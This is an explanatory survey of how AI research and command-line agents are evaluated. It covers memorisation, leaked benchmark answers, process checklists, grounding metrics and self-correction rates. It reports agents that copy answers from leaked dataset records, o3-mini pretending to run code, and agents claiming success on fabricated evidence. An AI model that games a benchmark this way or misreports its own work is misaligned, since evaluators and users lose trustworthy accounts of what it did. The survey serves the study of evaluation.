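An agent that answers a search question usually leaves only a name, a date or a number, whereas a customer service agent leaves a database that a grader can inspect. BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 1,266 search questions with short answers. Each describes its target through several indirect clues, so the answer is hard to find but easy to confirm. GAIA, an older test of general assistants, mixes web searches with reading documents, images and spreadsheets. Both benchmarks compare a short final answer with a stored reference.

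An agent can match the reference answer without doing the research. It may remember the answer from training and search only to confirm it. It may infer the answer from the snippet under a search result and never open the page. Or it may find a copy of the benchmark online that includes the answers.

### What the agent knew before it searched

The simplest way to measure how much memory contributes is to take away the agent's tools. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) did this with six recent models on four benchmarks, including BrowseComp and GAIA, and gave each model four attempts per question. Without tools, the models got at least one attempt right on an average of 38.9% of the questions, with a range of 20.4% to 62.0% depending on the model and benchmark.

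Two models with similar BrowseComp scores turned out to depend on search to very different degrees:

| Model | Solved without tools | Gain from tools | Solved with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 28.5 points | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.4% | 49.4 points | 69.8% |

Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *Glasseek* that GPT-5.5 correctly answered up to 28% of BrowseComp questions in a single response without search, while a group of much smaller open models averaged 1.5%. Tools account for 39% of MiniMax's score and 71% of DeepSeek's.

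Models also rely on memory when they write search queries. *LiveBrowseComp* used a version of BrowseComp with a fixed library of documents to trace where the key information in each query first appeared. More than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from anything it had retrieved, and the share rose above 60% late in the runs. When a search returned a document that supported the answer, the model used that evidence within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

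An agent that remembers an answer and then properly confirms it can still be doing good research. Its answer is no more lucky than the roots of an equation that were guessed and then checked. But a score that includes such answers partly measures what the model already knows, so it may not predict how well the agent will do on questions about things the model has never encountered.

To test that case, *LiveBrowseComp* introduced 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the benchmark. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although human searchers needed about as much effort on both. The order of models can also change. In results collected by Pang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 leads Gemini 3 Pro on BrowseComp by 65.8% to 59.2% but trails it on the new questions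 by 28.0% to 51.0%. However, these scores come from separate reports with different settings. The protection against answers from memory is temporary, because the questions date from May 2026 at the latest and developers will eventually train models on newer data.

### When the search finds the benchmark

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage during a search. At the first, the search results contain a URL that reveals the benchmark's name or a question's identifier. At the second, the agent finds the question's context, such as the article it was based on. At the third, the agent finds the question with its answer.

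The third level clearly defeats the purpose of the test. The second is harder to fault, because finding the article that contains the answer is often the task in a search question.

Pang and colleagues looked for the third kind in five open agents' runs on BrowseComp. They counted a run as leaked only if a keyword filter flagged its queries or page requests and a language model confirmed that the returned text closely matched the question. They then blocked the known sources, including dataset pages and code repositories, and measured accuracy again:

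| Agent | Leaked runs | Accuracy on leaked runs, before → after blocking | Overall accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% → 51.9% | 71.3% → 70.8% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% → 76.2% | 64.2% → 64.1% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% → 75.4% | 70.2% → 69.6% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% → 62.2% | 68.6% → 65.9% |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% → 46.5% | 63.4% → 58.3% |

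The five agents stay in the same order, but Agents-A1 falls below the 61.6% scored by the researchers' own 9-billion-parameter model, which they tested with the sources blocked from the start.

All five agents could still answer many of the leaked questions without the leak, so their corrected scores depend on the method of correction. Agents-A1's score drops to 58.3% when its leaked questions are retried without the leak. It would be about 59.8% if those questions were left out, and about 53.1% if all its leaked runs were marked wrong. Marking them all wrong assumes that the agent could not have answered any of the questions without the leak, which is false for nearly half.

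Anthropic has used two of these methods. After a better detector flagged 11 unintended solutions in Claude Opus 4.6's multi-agent BrowseComp results, the company blocked the leaks and ran those problems again. Eight answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reports that 5 of 11 answers were still correct after the same procedure. In the single-agent tests, it marked the newly flagged solutions wrong.

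Finding a benchmark's answer does not prove that an agent used it, as individual runs show. One agent had to determine when the Kenyan author Ken Walibora worked as a probation officer. It suspected that the question came from a benchmark, searched for the exact wording, and found a dataset record with the answer, 1988–96, which it had already found in independent sources. Another agent opened a dataset page because it might contain the answer, read "Chikwe" in the reference-answer field, and said that the entry gave the answer directly. A third found a complaint on GitHub that BrowseComp had misspelled the name Tobias Smollett. It repeated the correction in its reasoning, but the grader marked its final answer wrong.

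Pang and colleagues accept that such excerpts do not establish what caused a correct answer. The Chikwe run comes closest to doing so, because the agent's output attributed the answer to the record.

### A checklist for each question

Blocking known leaks does not show whether the agent did the research. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) propose a checklist of required steps for each question. A language model reads the whole trajectory, including tool calls hidden from the user, and answers yes or no to each item. The *compliance score* is the share of items answered yes, weighted by how important the checklist's author considers each step.

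They wrote 99 items for 15 GAIA questions. They also wrote five new questions, with 34 items, because some agents were finding GAIA answers online.

One of the new questions refers to the Formula 1 race in which Kimi Räikkönen told his team to leave him alone because he knew what he was doing. The agent has to find the total points scored by drivers older than 28 at the next race. To do this, it has to identify the first race as the 2012 Abu Dhabi Grand Prix, find from the season's calendar that the United States Grand Prix came next, get the results, and check the drivers' ages. The drivers over 28 who scored were Alonso (15 points), Massa (12), Button (10), Räikkönen (8) and Senna (1), for a total of 46. Most of the checklist's 12 items require the agent to run a search, read a source or reach a particular intermediate finding, and the last requires it to add up the points with a code interpreter.

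Three agents, built on different OpenAI models, handled the question differently:

- *o3-mini* scored 25 out of 100 for compliance and got the answer wrong. It never checked the calendar, named the 2013 Australian Grand Prix as the next race, and pretended to run the code that would add the points.
- *GPT-4.1* scored 84 and answered 46. It completed every step except the last, because it added the points without the code interpreter.
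- *GPT-4.1-mini* scored 97, the highest of the three, and got the answer wrong. It followed the procedure almost perfectly but picked out the wrong drivers from the material it had gathered.

With equal weights, GPT-4.1 would have scored 92. The weighted scores imply that using the code interpreter counted for about 16% of the total and identifying the right drivers for only about 3%. Gritta and colleagues deliberately penalised misuse of tools more than errors of reasoning. But adding five small numbers without a calculator gives little reason to doubt the answer, while choosing the wrong drivers invalidates it. On this question, the score was a better measure of whether the model followed instructions than of whether its answer was well supported.

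The pattern across all 20 questions was similar:

| Model | Weighted compliance, new questions | Weighted compliance, GAIA | Correct, new questions | Correct, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 4 of 5 | 8 of 15 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 79.6 | 70.2 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 15 |
| o3-mini | 39.7 | 44.3 | 2 of 5 | 6 of 15 |

On GAIA, o3-mini scored far lower on compliance than GPT-4.1-mini but got one more question right. Shortcuts could explain this, but a one-question difference could also be chance. Gritta and colleagues do not give separate compliance scores for correct answers, so the table does not show how many were lucky. The models are also well over a year old, so the study is better evidence that such checklists can work than of how today's agents behave.

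There is encouraging evidence that these checks are workable. As a judge, GPT-4.1 agreed with people on 95.6% of the GAIA items and 98.1% of the new ones. GPT-4.1-mini agreed on 95.6% and 92.7%, and o3-mini on 91.3% and 74.1%. Many items only require checking whether the log contains a certain action or fact, which is much easier than judging whether an argument is valid. The judges' answers varied more when an item was ambiguous.

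### Rewarding research or obedience

An agent may lose points on a checklist for taking a valid route that the checklist's author did not expect. Some of the published items seem too strict. One question involves the fish from *Finding Nemo*, and the first item on its checklist requires the agent to search for the fish's name, although almost any language model can identify Nemo as a clownfish without searching. Another item on the same checklist requires the agent to read the page at one exact web address, so an agent that found the same government record at a different address would lose the point.

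Gritta and colleagues recognise the problem and try to leave agents some freedom. Most items accept any of several tools, and one accepts either of two scientific names for a mollusc. An agent that fails an early item can still earn points for later ones. The weights can allow an agent to skip a search if it already knew where to look, while still penalising it for recalling a critical fact that it should have looked up. Gritta and colleagues also recommend reviewing the lists regularly and examining any run where accuracy and compliance diverge, since the agent may have found a new route. Because someone has to do the review, this is less automatic than the AgentLens approach of merging several successful runs into one reference.

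*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) specifies what an agent must check but not the order or method. The specification, called a contract, lists the places the agent must search, the documents it may use, and the date after which information is off limits. Suppose someone asks whether a company wrote a review after a particular incident, and it did not. An agent that looks only in the ticketing system and answers "no" is correct, but it has not looked where the reviews are kept. For questions of this type, the answer counts for 30% of the score and the search for 70%. Ordinary code computes the score. In one case, two language models each gave a plausible response at least 0.85, but it scored zero under the contract because the agent had never retrieved the document on which its answer depended.

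This works best with records that already have dates, access rules and known locations, such as a company's files. It works less well on the web, where nobody can list in advance every place an answer might legitimately appear. A contract can also accidentally reintroduce a preferred route to the answer, because the software drafts it from one observed run and relies on a person to correct the draft.

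### Scoring the support for an answer

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use formulas instead of a list of steps. They give each trajectory a utility score

U = correct × √(E × C),

where "correct" is 1 or 0, E is efficiency, and C is the average of two scores for evidence grounding and robustness.

To compute *evidence grounding*, they split the final answer into N separate claims. A second model estimates the probability pᵢ that the evidence cited for claim i supports it. The score is the geometric mean,

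G = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N).

A single unsupported claim sharply lowers the geometric mean. For example, probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.65 but a geometric mean of 0.36.

*Robustness* measures how quickly the agent recovers from misleading information that the researchers planted. It equals e^(−0.1D), where D is the average number of steps the agent takes to recover, so an agent that averages five steps scores 0.61.

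*Efficiency* is

E = (1 + 0.05 ln T) / (1 + ln K),

where T is the number of actions and K their total cost. An action costs up to 50% more if it and the one before it both failed to bring the agent closer to the answer and returned similar text. Closeness here means the similarity between the retrieved text and the reference answer. If every action cost 1, a ten-step run without penalties would score only 0.34. The published efficiencies are much higher, so they must rest on smaller action costs, which the paper's list of settings does not include.

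Chen and colleagues tested nine agents on 500 research tasks, a fifth of which contained planted traps. These are the results for five of them:

| Agent | Pass rate | Efficiency (E) | Grounding (G) | C | Utility (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.2% | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 75.4% | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 65.8% | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
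| WebSailor-V2-30B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| AgentFounder-30B | 60.1% | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 has the highest pass rate of the open models, but AgentFounder has the highest utility. Chen and colleagues call this a "high-score illusion". Most of the utility gap comes from efficiency, and grounding differs by only 0.05, so the result reflects wasted effort more than unsupported answers.

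The utility figures also do not fit the definition. A wrong answer has a utility of zero, so an agent's average utility cannot exceed its pass rate, yet AgentFounder has an average utility of 0.81 and a pass rate of 60.1%. The figures would make sense if they were averaged over successful runs only. Multiplying each pass rate by √(E × C) gives average utilities of roughly 0.54 for AgentFounder and WebSailor and 0.50 for DeepSeek. AgentFounder would still be ahead of DeepSeek, but by 0.04 instead of 0.16.

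Even if the averages were correct, grounding would measure only whether the cited page supports the claim, not whether the agent got the answer from that page. An agent that remembers a fact and later finds a page to cite can get full marks. So can an agent that opens a leaked benchmark record, since a page containing both the question and the answer supports the claim. The leak might also improve the agent's efficiency, because it reaches text very similar to the reference answer in a few steps.

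### Taking the evidence away

Researchers can test whether an answer depended on the evidence by deleting the passages that support it and running the agent again. In *Rethinking Agentic RAG*, Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026) did this with three datasets of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, using 400 questions from each. They sorted the results into three outcomes: the agent refused to answer, as they wanted (*refusal*), gave a wrong answer that the remaining text does not support (*hallucination*), or still gave the correct answer (*gold leak*).

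They compared two search tools, using the same language model for both. The hybrid tool combines keyword matching with similarity of meaning. The logical tool lets the agent specify exact phrases and combine terms with AND, OR and NOT. Each cell gives the hybrid result first and the logical result second:

| Dataset | Refusal | Hallucination | Gold leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 91.3% / 94.3% | 5.0% / 2.8% | 3.8% / 3.0% |
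| HotpotQA | 66.0% / 73.3% | 16.0% / 11.0% | 18.0% / 15.8% |
| MuSiQue | 72.8% / 80.8% | 17.5% / 11.0% | 9.8% / 8.3% |
| Average | 76.7% / 82.8% | 12.8% / 8.3% | 10.5% / 9.0% |

Zeng and colleagues suggest that the logical tool led to more refusals because repeated failures of a precise query are a clear sign that the information is missing, whereas the hybrid tool may still return something related. With 1,200 questions per tool, the difference in refusals is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the difference in gold leaks could plausibly be.

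A gold leak proves that the agent did not need the deleted passages to answer correctly, but not that it guessed. The model may have learned the fact in training, or another passage may contain it. Some of the questions also offer two options, which makes a guess more likely to succeed.

A low rate of gold leaks doesn't prove that the agent's usual answers come from the documents, either. Without a search tool, the same model answered 51.1% of the datasets' questions correctly, but after a search that found no support, it gave the correct answer only about 10% of the time. It evidently withheld many answers it could have produced from memory. When the passages are available, such an agent may still recall the answer first and use the search to confirm it.

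*LiveBrowseComp* found a similar drop but interpreted it differently. The six models it tested solved an average of 26.1% of BrowseComp questions without tools, but only 6.2% when they could search a library from which the researchers had removed the supporting documents. The paper treats this as a failure, because a robust agent should keep a plausible answer when a search finds nothing useful. Zeng and colleagues would count an agent that declined to answer as a success. The right view depends on whether the user wants the agent's best guess or an answer that a document supports. The 6.2% figure doesn't show whether the models behaved well, because the scoring treats a refusal the same as a wrong answer taken from a misleading document.

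In Zeng and colleagues' study, when the agent answered despite the missing passages, it was right 45% of the time with the hybrid tool and 52% with the logical one. That is far better than picking names at random, so the model clearly had some relevant information. But about half of these answers were wrong, and if an agent states them as confidently as answers backed by evidence, a user who sees only the answer cannot tell the two apart.

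Combining the tests better shows where a correct answer came from. If an agent repeatedly fails a question without tools, answers it with the documents, and declines to answer when the supporting passages are removed, the documents very probably produced the answer. If it also answers correctly without tools, removing the passages cannot show whether it found the answer in the documents or only used them to confirm what it already knew. Replacing the true answer in the documents with a matched false one, as Luo and Peng do, can help distinguish these cases. An agent that repeats the false answer is relying on the documents, while one that still gives the true answer is relying on what it already knew.

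## Command-line tasks: measuring whether agents find and repair their own errors

An agent at a command line can test its own work by compiling a program, running it on an example or reading back a file it has written. The final score does not show how often these checks catch a mistake. But researchers can reconstruct an agent's first complete attempt, grade it, and see what the agent did about any error. The results are also relevant to an older dispute over whether language models can correct themselves.

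### The dispute over self-correction

Early studies reported large gains when models reviewed their own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that some of those gains depended on the reference answers. In those cases, the earlier researchers had stopped the review as soon as an answer matched the reference, so a model could retry a wrong answer but never spoil a correct one.

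With this help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning. Guessing could explain most of the rise. Each question has five options, so two different guesses among the remaining four would fix half of the wrong answers and bring the score to 87.9%.

When Huang and colleagues removed the reference answers, GPT-3.5's score on the same test fell to 38.1% after one round of review. GPT-4's score on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5%. The researchers concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning.

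*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argued the opposite, but later work has examined when self-correction helps. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their answers without tools or hints. The largest gains came on satisfiability problems, where the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. These values are hard to find but easy to check, and revision removed 66% of the errors on average. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong.

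*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open models on reading, arithmetic and causal reasoning. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. A model that is usually right has little to gain from revising, because it has few wrong answers to repair and many right ones to spoil. Phi-4-reasoning-plus first answered 1,220 of 1,319 GSM8K questions correctly. On the second pass, it repaired 27 of its wrong answers (27%) but spoiled 31 of its right ones (2.5%).

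As of late 2026, the evidence doesn't support a general answer on whether models can correct their own errors. Unaided revision tends to help when answers are easy to check or first drafts are poor, and it can do harm when the drafts are mostly right. Huang and colleagues' claim covered only models without outside feedback, and a command line provides such feedback. An agent can learn from a compiler that a draft is broken, but it still has to choose a useful check, understand the result and find a repair.

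### Replaying the first complete attempt

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of command-line tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page, each task consists of an instruction, a container (an isolated computing environment) and a test script. The score depends only on whether the container passes the tests when the agent stops.

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, looked behind that score on TerminalBench2.1, which has 89 tasks. They ran ten agents three times on each task and analysed every trajectory in four steps:

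1. Three language models read the trajectory without seeing its official result. They pick the exact tool call after which the container first held a complete solution. This candidate may be wrong, but a plan or a half-finished file does not count.
2. Software repeats the recorded commands up to that call in a fresh container and runs the official grader there. This shows whether the candidate was right, which the agent itself never learned.
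3. The three language models classify the agent's first round of checks on the candidate. The checks either exposed an error, exposed none, or gave no usable result.
4. The researchers compare both verdicts with the official result at the end of the run.

In one task, GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a language whose compiler accepts only valid proofs. It filled both gaps in the file to produce a complete candidate proof, which failed when the run was replayed to that point and graded. The agent then compiled the file itself and got an error message. It had applied an assumption in a way that changed both sides of an equation, so the two sides still did not match. It replaced that step, compiled the file again without errors, and passed.

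Seven rates summarise the results. Each is a conditional probability, averaged first over an agent's three runs and then over the ten agents:

| Rate | Definition | Mean | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often agents check a candidate | P(check, given a candidate) | 99.53% | 98.1–100% |
| How often checking gives a usable result | P(error or no error reported, given a check) | 99.36% | 98.8–100% |
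| How often checks catch a wrong candidate | P(error reported, given a wrong candidate) | 61.43% | 48.9–71.5% |
| How often a reported error is real | P(wrong candidate, given an error reported) | 92.65% | 85.5–98.7% |
| How often a right candidate passes | P(no error reported, given a right candidate) | 90.25% | 86.8–93.1% |
| How often a passed candidate is right | P(right candidate, given no error reported) | 51.52% | 29.8–67.3% |
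| How often agents repair a detected error | P(right at the end, given a wrong candidate and an error reported) | 49.36% | 23.7–75.7% |

Average accuracy rose from 31.9% for the candidates to 57.3% at the end, a gain of 25.4 percentage points. Roughly two in five successful runs therefore began with a wrong candidate. These results measure the detection and repair rates that the two-agent example assumed.

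The near-universal checking is less impressive than it looks, because even listing a directory to confirm that a file exists counts as a check. A candidate can therefore pass a check that tested almost nothing.

### One hundred candidates

Suppose the ten agents produce 100 candidates at the average rates, 32 of them right and 68 wrong. Ignoring the few checks without a usable result, the agents' checks sort them like this:

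| | Error reported | No error reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong candidates | 42 | 26 | 68 |
| Right candidates | 3 | 29 | 32 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Of the 45 reported errors, 42 (93%) are real, but of the 55 candidates that pass, only 29 (53%) are right. Both percentages are close to the published averages.

The calculation also works backwards. If c is the share of candidates that are right, the published rates for passing candidates require

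0.5152 = 0.9025c / (0.9025c + 0.3857(1 − c)),

which gives c = 0.31. The same calculation from the rates for reported errors gives 0.33. The reported initial accuracy, 31.93%, lies between the two. The small gaps arise because every published figure is an average over ten agents, and an average of ratios usually differs from the ratio of the averages. For GPT-5.5 alone, the first calculation gives 49.7%, and the reported figure is 49.2%.

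Passing the check is only weak evidence that a candidate is right, partly because most candidates are wrong. Before the check, the odds that a candidate is right are 32 to 68, or 0.47. A right candidate is 2.34 times as likely to pass as a wrong one (0.9025/0.3857), so a pass raises the odds to 1.10, a probability of 52%. If 80% of candidates were right at first, a candidate that passed the same check would have a 90% chance of being right.

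The differences between agents show this clearly:

| Agent | Initial accuracy | Wrong candidates caught | Passed candidates that were right | Detected errors repaired | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 63.4% | 54.1% | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 55.8% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
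| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 75.5% | 78.7% |

Qwen3.5-9B catches a larger share of its wrong candidates than GPT-5.5 does, but a pass from GPT-5.5 is more than twice as reliable because far more of its candidates are right.

The stronger agents probably catch fewer errors because their candidates don't contain the easy ones. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for unaided models, that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which resist correction. The detection rates above are consistent with this explanation, but the repair rates are not. Once its checks expose an error, GPT-5.5 repairs it three times as often as Qwen3.5-9B does.

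### Where the 25 points come from

In the example, agents repair about 21 of the 42 detected errors. Adding those to the 32 candidates that were right at first gives 53, which is less than the reported final accuracy of 57.3%. The real shortfall is larger, because the agents with the most errors to repair are the worst at repairing them. When the gain is calculated separately for each agent, repairs of detected errors add only 18.5 points on average. The other 7 or so points of the 25.4-point gain must come mostly from wrong candidates in which the first round of checks found no errors.

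DeepSeek-V4-Flash has the largest unexplained part. Its published rates imply that at least half of the errors its first checks missed were gone by the end of the run. The agent may have found them in a later check or removed them by accident while changing something else. The language models that marked the candidates may also have placed some of them too early, so that unfinished work looked like an error. The published figures don't distinguish these cases. The 61.43% figure covers only errors caught in the first round of checks, so the share that agents eventually catch is probably higher.

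The gain is probably a slight underestimate. GPT-5.5's initial accuracy of 49.2% matches 129 of the 262 candidates that the researchers could replay, while its final accuracy of 78.7% matches 210 of all 267 runs. So the final figure includes runs that never produced a candidate, most of which presumably failed.

Luo and colleagues stress that repair rate correlates almost perfectly with final accuracy across the ten agents (r = 0.98). But initial accuracy, calculated from the same published figures, correlates with final accuracy just as strongly (r = 0.98). Better agents do better at both stages, so the correlation does not show that repair is the cause of success.

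Their training experiment is better evidence that checking and repair matter in their own right. They let small Qwen models produce a candidate, had the stronger GLM-5.2 check and repair it, and trained the small models on GLM-5.2's part of the successful runs. Final accuracy rose by 9.7 to 16.9 points. Replay showed that, on average, 5.5 points of the improvement came from better first candidates and 7.2 from larger gains after the first candidate.

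### Evidence that agents ignore

Agents often fail to use evidence they already have. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 Terminal-Bench runs by seven older models. In one run, GPT-5 tried to enter a project's directory, but the command failed without printing anything. The agent took the lack of output to mean that the command had worked, and built a website in the wrong place. The first error message appeared 21 steps later.

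*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 68 of the failed runs it examined (72%), the trajectory contained evidence contradicting the agent's mistake before the failure became visible. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of these runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on unchanged. Because the study examined only failed runs, it does not show how often agents notice such evidence and succeed.

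Zhao and colleagues found visible error signals about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Part of this difference comes from the method. The researchers counted only responses made before a run became unrecoverable, which they defined in hindsight as the point after which no recovery occurred. In failed runs, that point typically came one step after the decisive error, which left agents little time to respond.

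They also found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error, counting errors anywhere in the run, including those made before there was a complete candidate. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success on fabricated evidence, so an agent's report that a check passed is weaker evidence than the check's recorded output.

### Planting an error

Replay depends on the mistakes that agents happen to make, which vary in difficulty from agent to agent. Researchers can instead plant the same known error for every model and observe how each one responds.

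Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors in two positions. In one version the error was in the user's message, and in the other it was in the model's own unfinished answer, which the model then continued. The errors ranged from "1 + 1 = 3" to faulty steps in competition mathematics. Tsui defined the *self-correction blind spot* as

1 − P(right final answer, given the error in the model's answer) / P(right final answer, given the error in the user's message).

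A model that corrects 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of the same errors in its own answer has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that weren't specially trained to reason. These models could evidently have fixed many of the errors they left in their own answers. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, and models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot.

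The 64.5% was measured on planted errors, which the models might never have made themselves, so it does not estimate how often they miss their own. When Tsui showed models real errors that they had made and left uncorrected, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%, so a change of position was not enough for them to catch most of these errors.

Measured correction rates also depend on what counts as a correction. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted false steps such as "5 × 16 = 96" and counted a correction only if the model explicitly rejected the false step. Llama-3.3-70B rejected none of 30 such errors in its own reasoning, but rejected 26 when the same text also appeared in a block labelled as memory. However, the models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false step, so outcome grading would have counted many of these cases as recoveries.

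Testing agents that use tools requires a different kind of planted error. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) intercepts an agent's first tool call and changes one detail, such as replacing London with Manchester. The agent can discover the change only by noticing that the result is for the wrong city.

In *ParaRecover*, Guan, Yin and Shen (2026) gave models tool-use runs containing 14 types of error, some planted and some natural. On the easier set, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 94.8% of tasks and GPT-4o mini 89.3%, but their scores for the quality of their new plans differed much more, at 55.2 and 29.8 out of 100. Plans also lost marks for wasted steps or unnecessary changes, so a low plan score does not necessarily mean that a correct result was lucky.

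Other tests start agents from real mistakes. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) tested five models by giving them the container and command history left by a weaker agent's failed run. Average accuracy was 11.2%, compared with 26.3% from a fresh start. Selection may explain part of the drop, since the benchmark keeps only tasks that the weaker agent failed. But models also did worse when they saw the full history of the failed attempt than when they saw only the container, which selection cannot explain.

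*SecondChance* (2026) restarts agents just after a natural error and varies how much help they get. On its function-calling tasks, telling the agent that there was an error, or where it was, made almost no difference. Guidance on the repair raised the number of corrected runs from 10 to 70 out of 228, though only 37 of those recovered completely. Finding the mistake was evidently not the main obstacle for these errors. Tsui's result with "Wait" suggests that it was for simple planted errors, since a prompt to look again was usually enough to fix them.

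### How far to trust the replay figures

Luo and colleagues' whole analysis depends on where three language-model judges place the first candidate. All three agreed on the exact placement in 74% of trajectories. On 20 trajectories that humans also labeled, the judges matched the human labels 77% to 87% of the time. But those labels covered whether there was a candidate, whether the agent checked it and what the check showed, so the comparison did not show whether the judges had placed the candidate at the right tool call.

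Replay also has limitations. About 4% of runs (15% for Qwen3.6-27B) never produced a candidate. Of the attempted replays, 98% gave a valid grade, but even these may not have recreated the original state, because a command that depends on the time, the network or a random number may produce a different result on the second run.

The analysis also assumes that the official grader is always right. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that five other benchmarks had marked as failures and found that the grader had rejected a valid result in 10.7% of them. At that rate, about 7 of the 68 candidates marked wrong in the example would be right. If all 7 had passed the agents' own checks, the reliability of a pass would rise from 53% to 65%.

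All ten agents used the same scaffold, Terminus-2. Its basic instructions do not tell the agent to test its work, so the agents chose their own checks. Other features of Terminus-2 could still encourage checking, and a different scaffold might produce different rates. In Zhao and colleagues' data, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 19% of tasks with one scaffold and 40% with Terminus-2.

Finally, an agent can repair an error by luck. The repair rate counts every case in which a check exposed an error and the final result was right. An agent that misdiagnosed the error, rewrote the whole program and removed the fault by chance would still be counted as having made a successful repair.

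Some repairs seem not to hold when an agent attempts the same task again. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) gave an ordinary agent new attempts at tasks on which it had already repaired a mistake. Although the agent had up to two full tries at each encounter, only 52.4% of the repairs held on the second encounter, and 42.9% held through the third. Most of the repairs that held on the second encounter also held on the third, so the agent seems to have made some repairs dependably and others only by chance. That distinction is uncertain, however, because the percentages could come from as few as 21 repairs.

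*ReTerm* (2026) uses a stricter definition, counting an error as recovered only if the trajectory shows the error, the correction and later evidence that the correction worked. A successful final result is not enough. The repaired Coq proof meets this standard because the agent recompiled it and the compiler accepted it. An accidental fix could also meet it if the agent tested the result afterwards, and by then the agent would have good reason to believe its answer was right.

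## How reliably a judge can tell sound reasoning from a lucky answer

When an agent's commands are replayed, a test script can settle whether its first attempt was right. Most process grading has no such test, so a person or an LLM judge reads a written trace, either a worked solution or the record of an agent's steps, and decides whether it is sound. The judge may misread the trace, as the panel that looked for solution hacking presumably did in many of the 25% of cases where it disagreed with experts. The trace may also not show what produced the answer, and then even a judge who reads it perfectly could reach the wrong verdict.

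### Judges that can see the correct answer

Researchers often give the judge the reference answer along with the solution. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues tested what difference that makes in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026). GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam in numbered steps, which gave 237 solutions with no planted errors. Physicists read 174 of the solutions, and two language models debated all 237. The lead author then settled disagreements without knowing which side had proposed which label. The final labels record whether each answer is right and where the first false step is, if any.

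Eight models acted as judges. In one condition, they saw only the question and the solution. In another, they also saw the reference answer, were told it was known to be correct, and were warned that a right answer does not imply sound reasoning.

The study's main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions that a judge flags and the share of clean ones that it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. Seeing the answer raised the judges' mean from 0.637 (95% interval 0.605 to 0.666) to 0.796 (0.760 to 0.832). That looks like a large improvement in judging reasoning, but it disappears where the final answer is right:

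| Solutions | Number | Flagged without the answer | Flagged with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 83 | about 65% | about 95% |
| Right answer, error in the reasoning | 24 | about 52% | about 44% |
| Right answer, no error | 130 | about 34% | about 24% |

When judges saw the answer, detection rose by 29.9 points on solutions with wrong answers. On the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, it fell by 8.3 points (interval −19.6 to +3.0), so seeing the answer may have made detection worse or made no difference. Judges became more willing to accept any solution whose answer matched. A program that only compares final answers would score 0.888 on this test, higher than the average judge in either condition, but it would miss all 24 of these flawed solutions.

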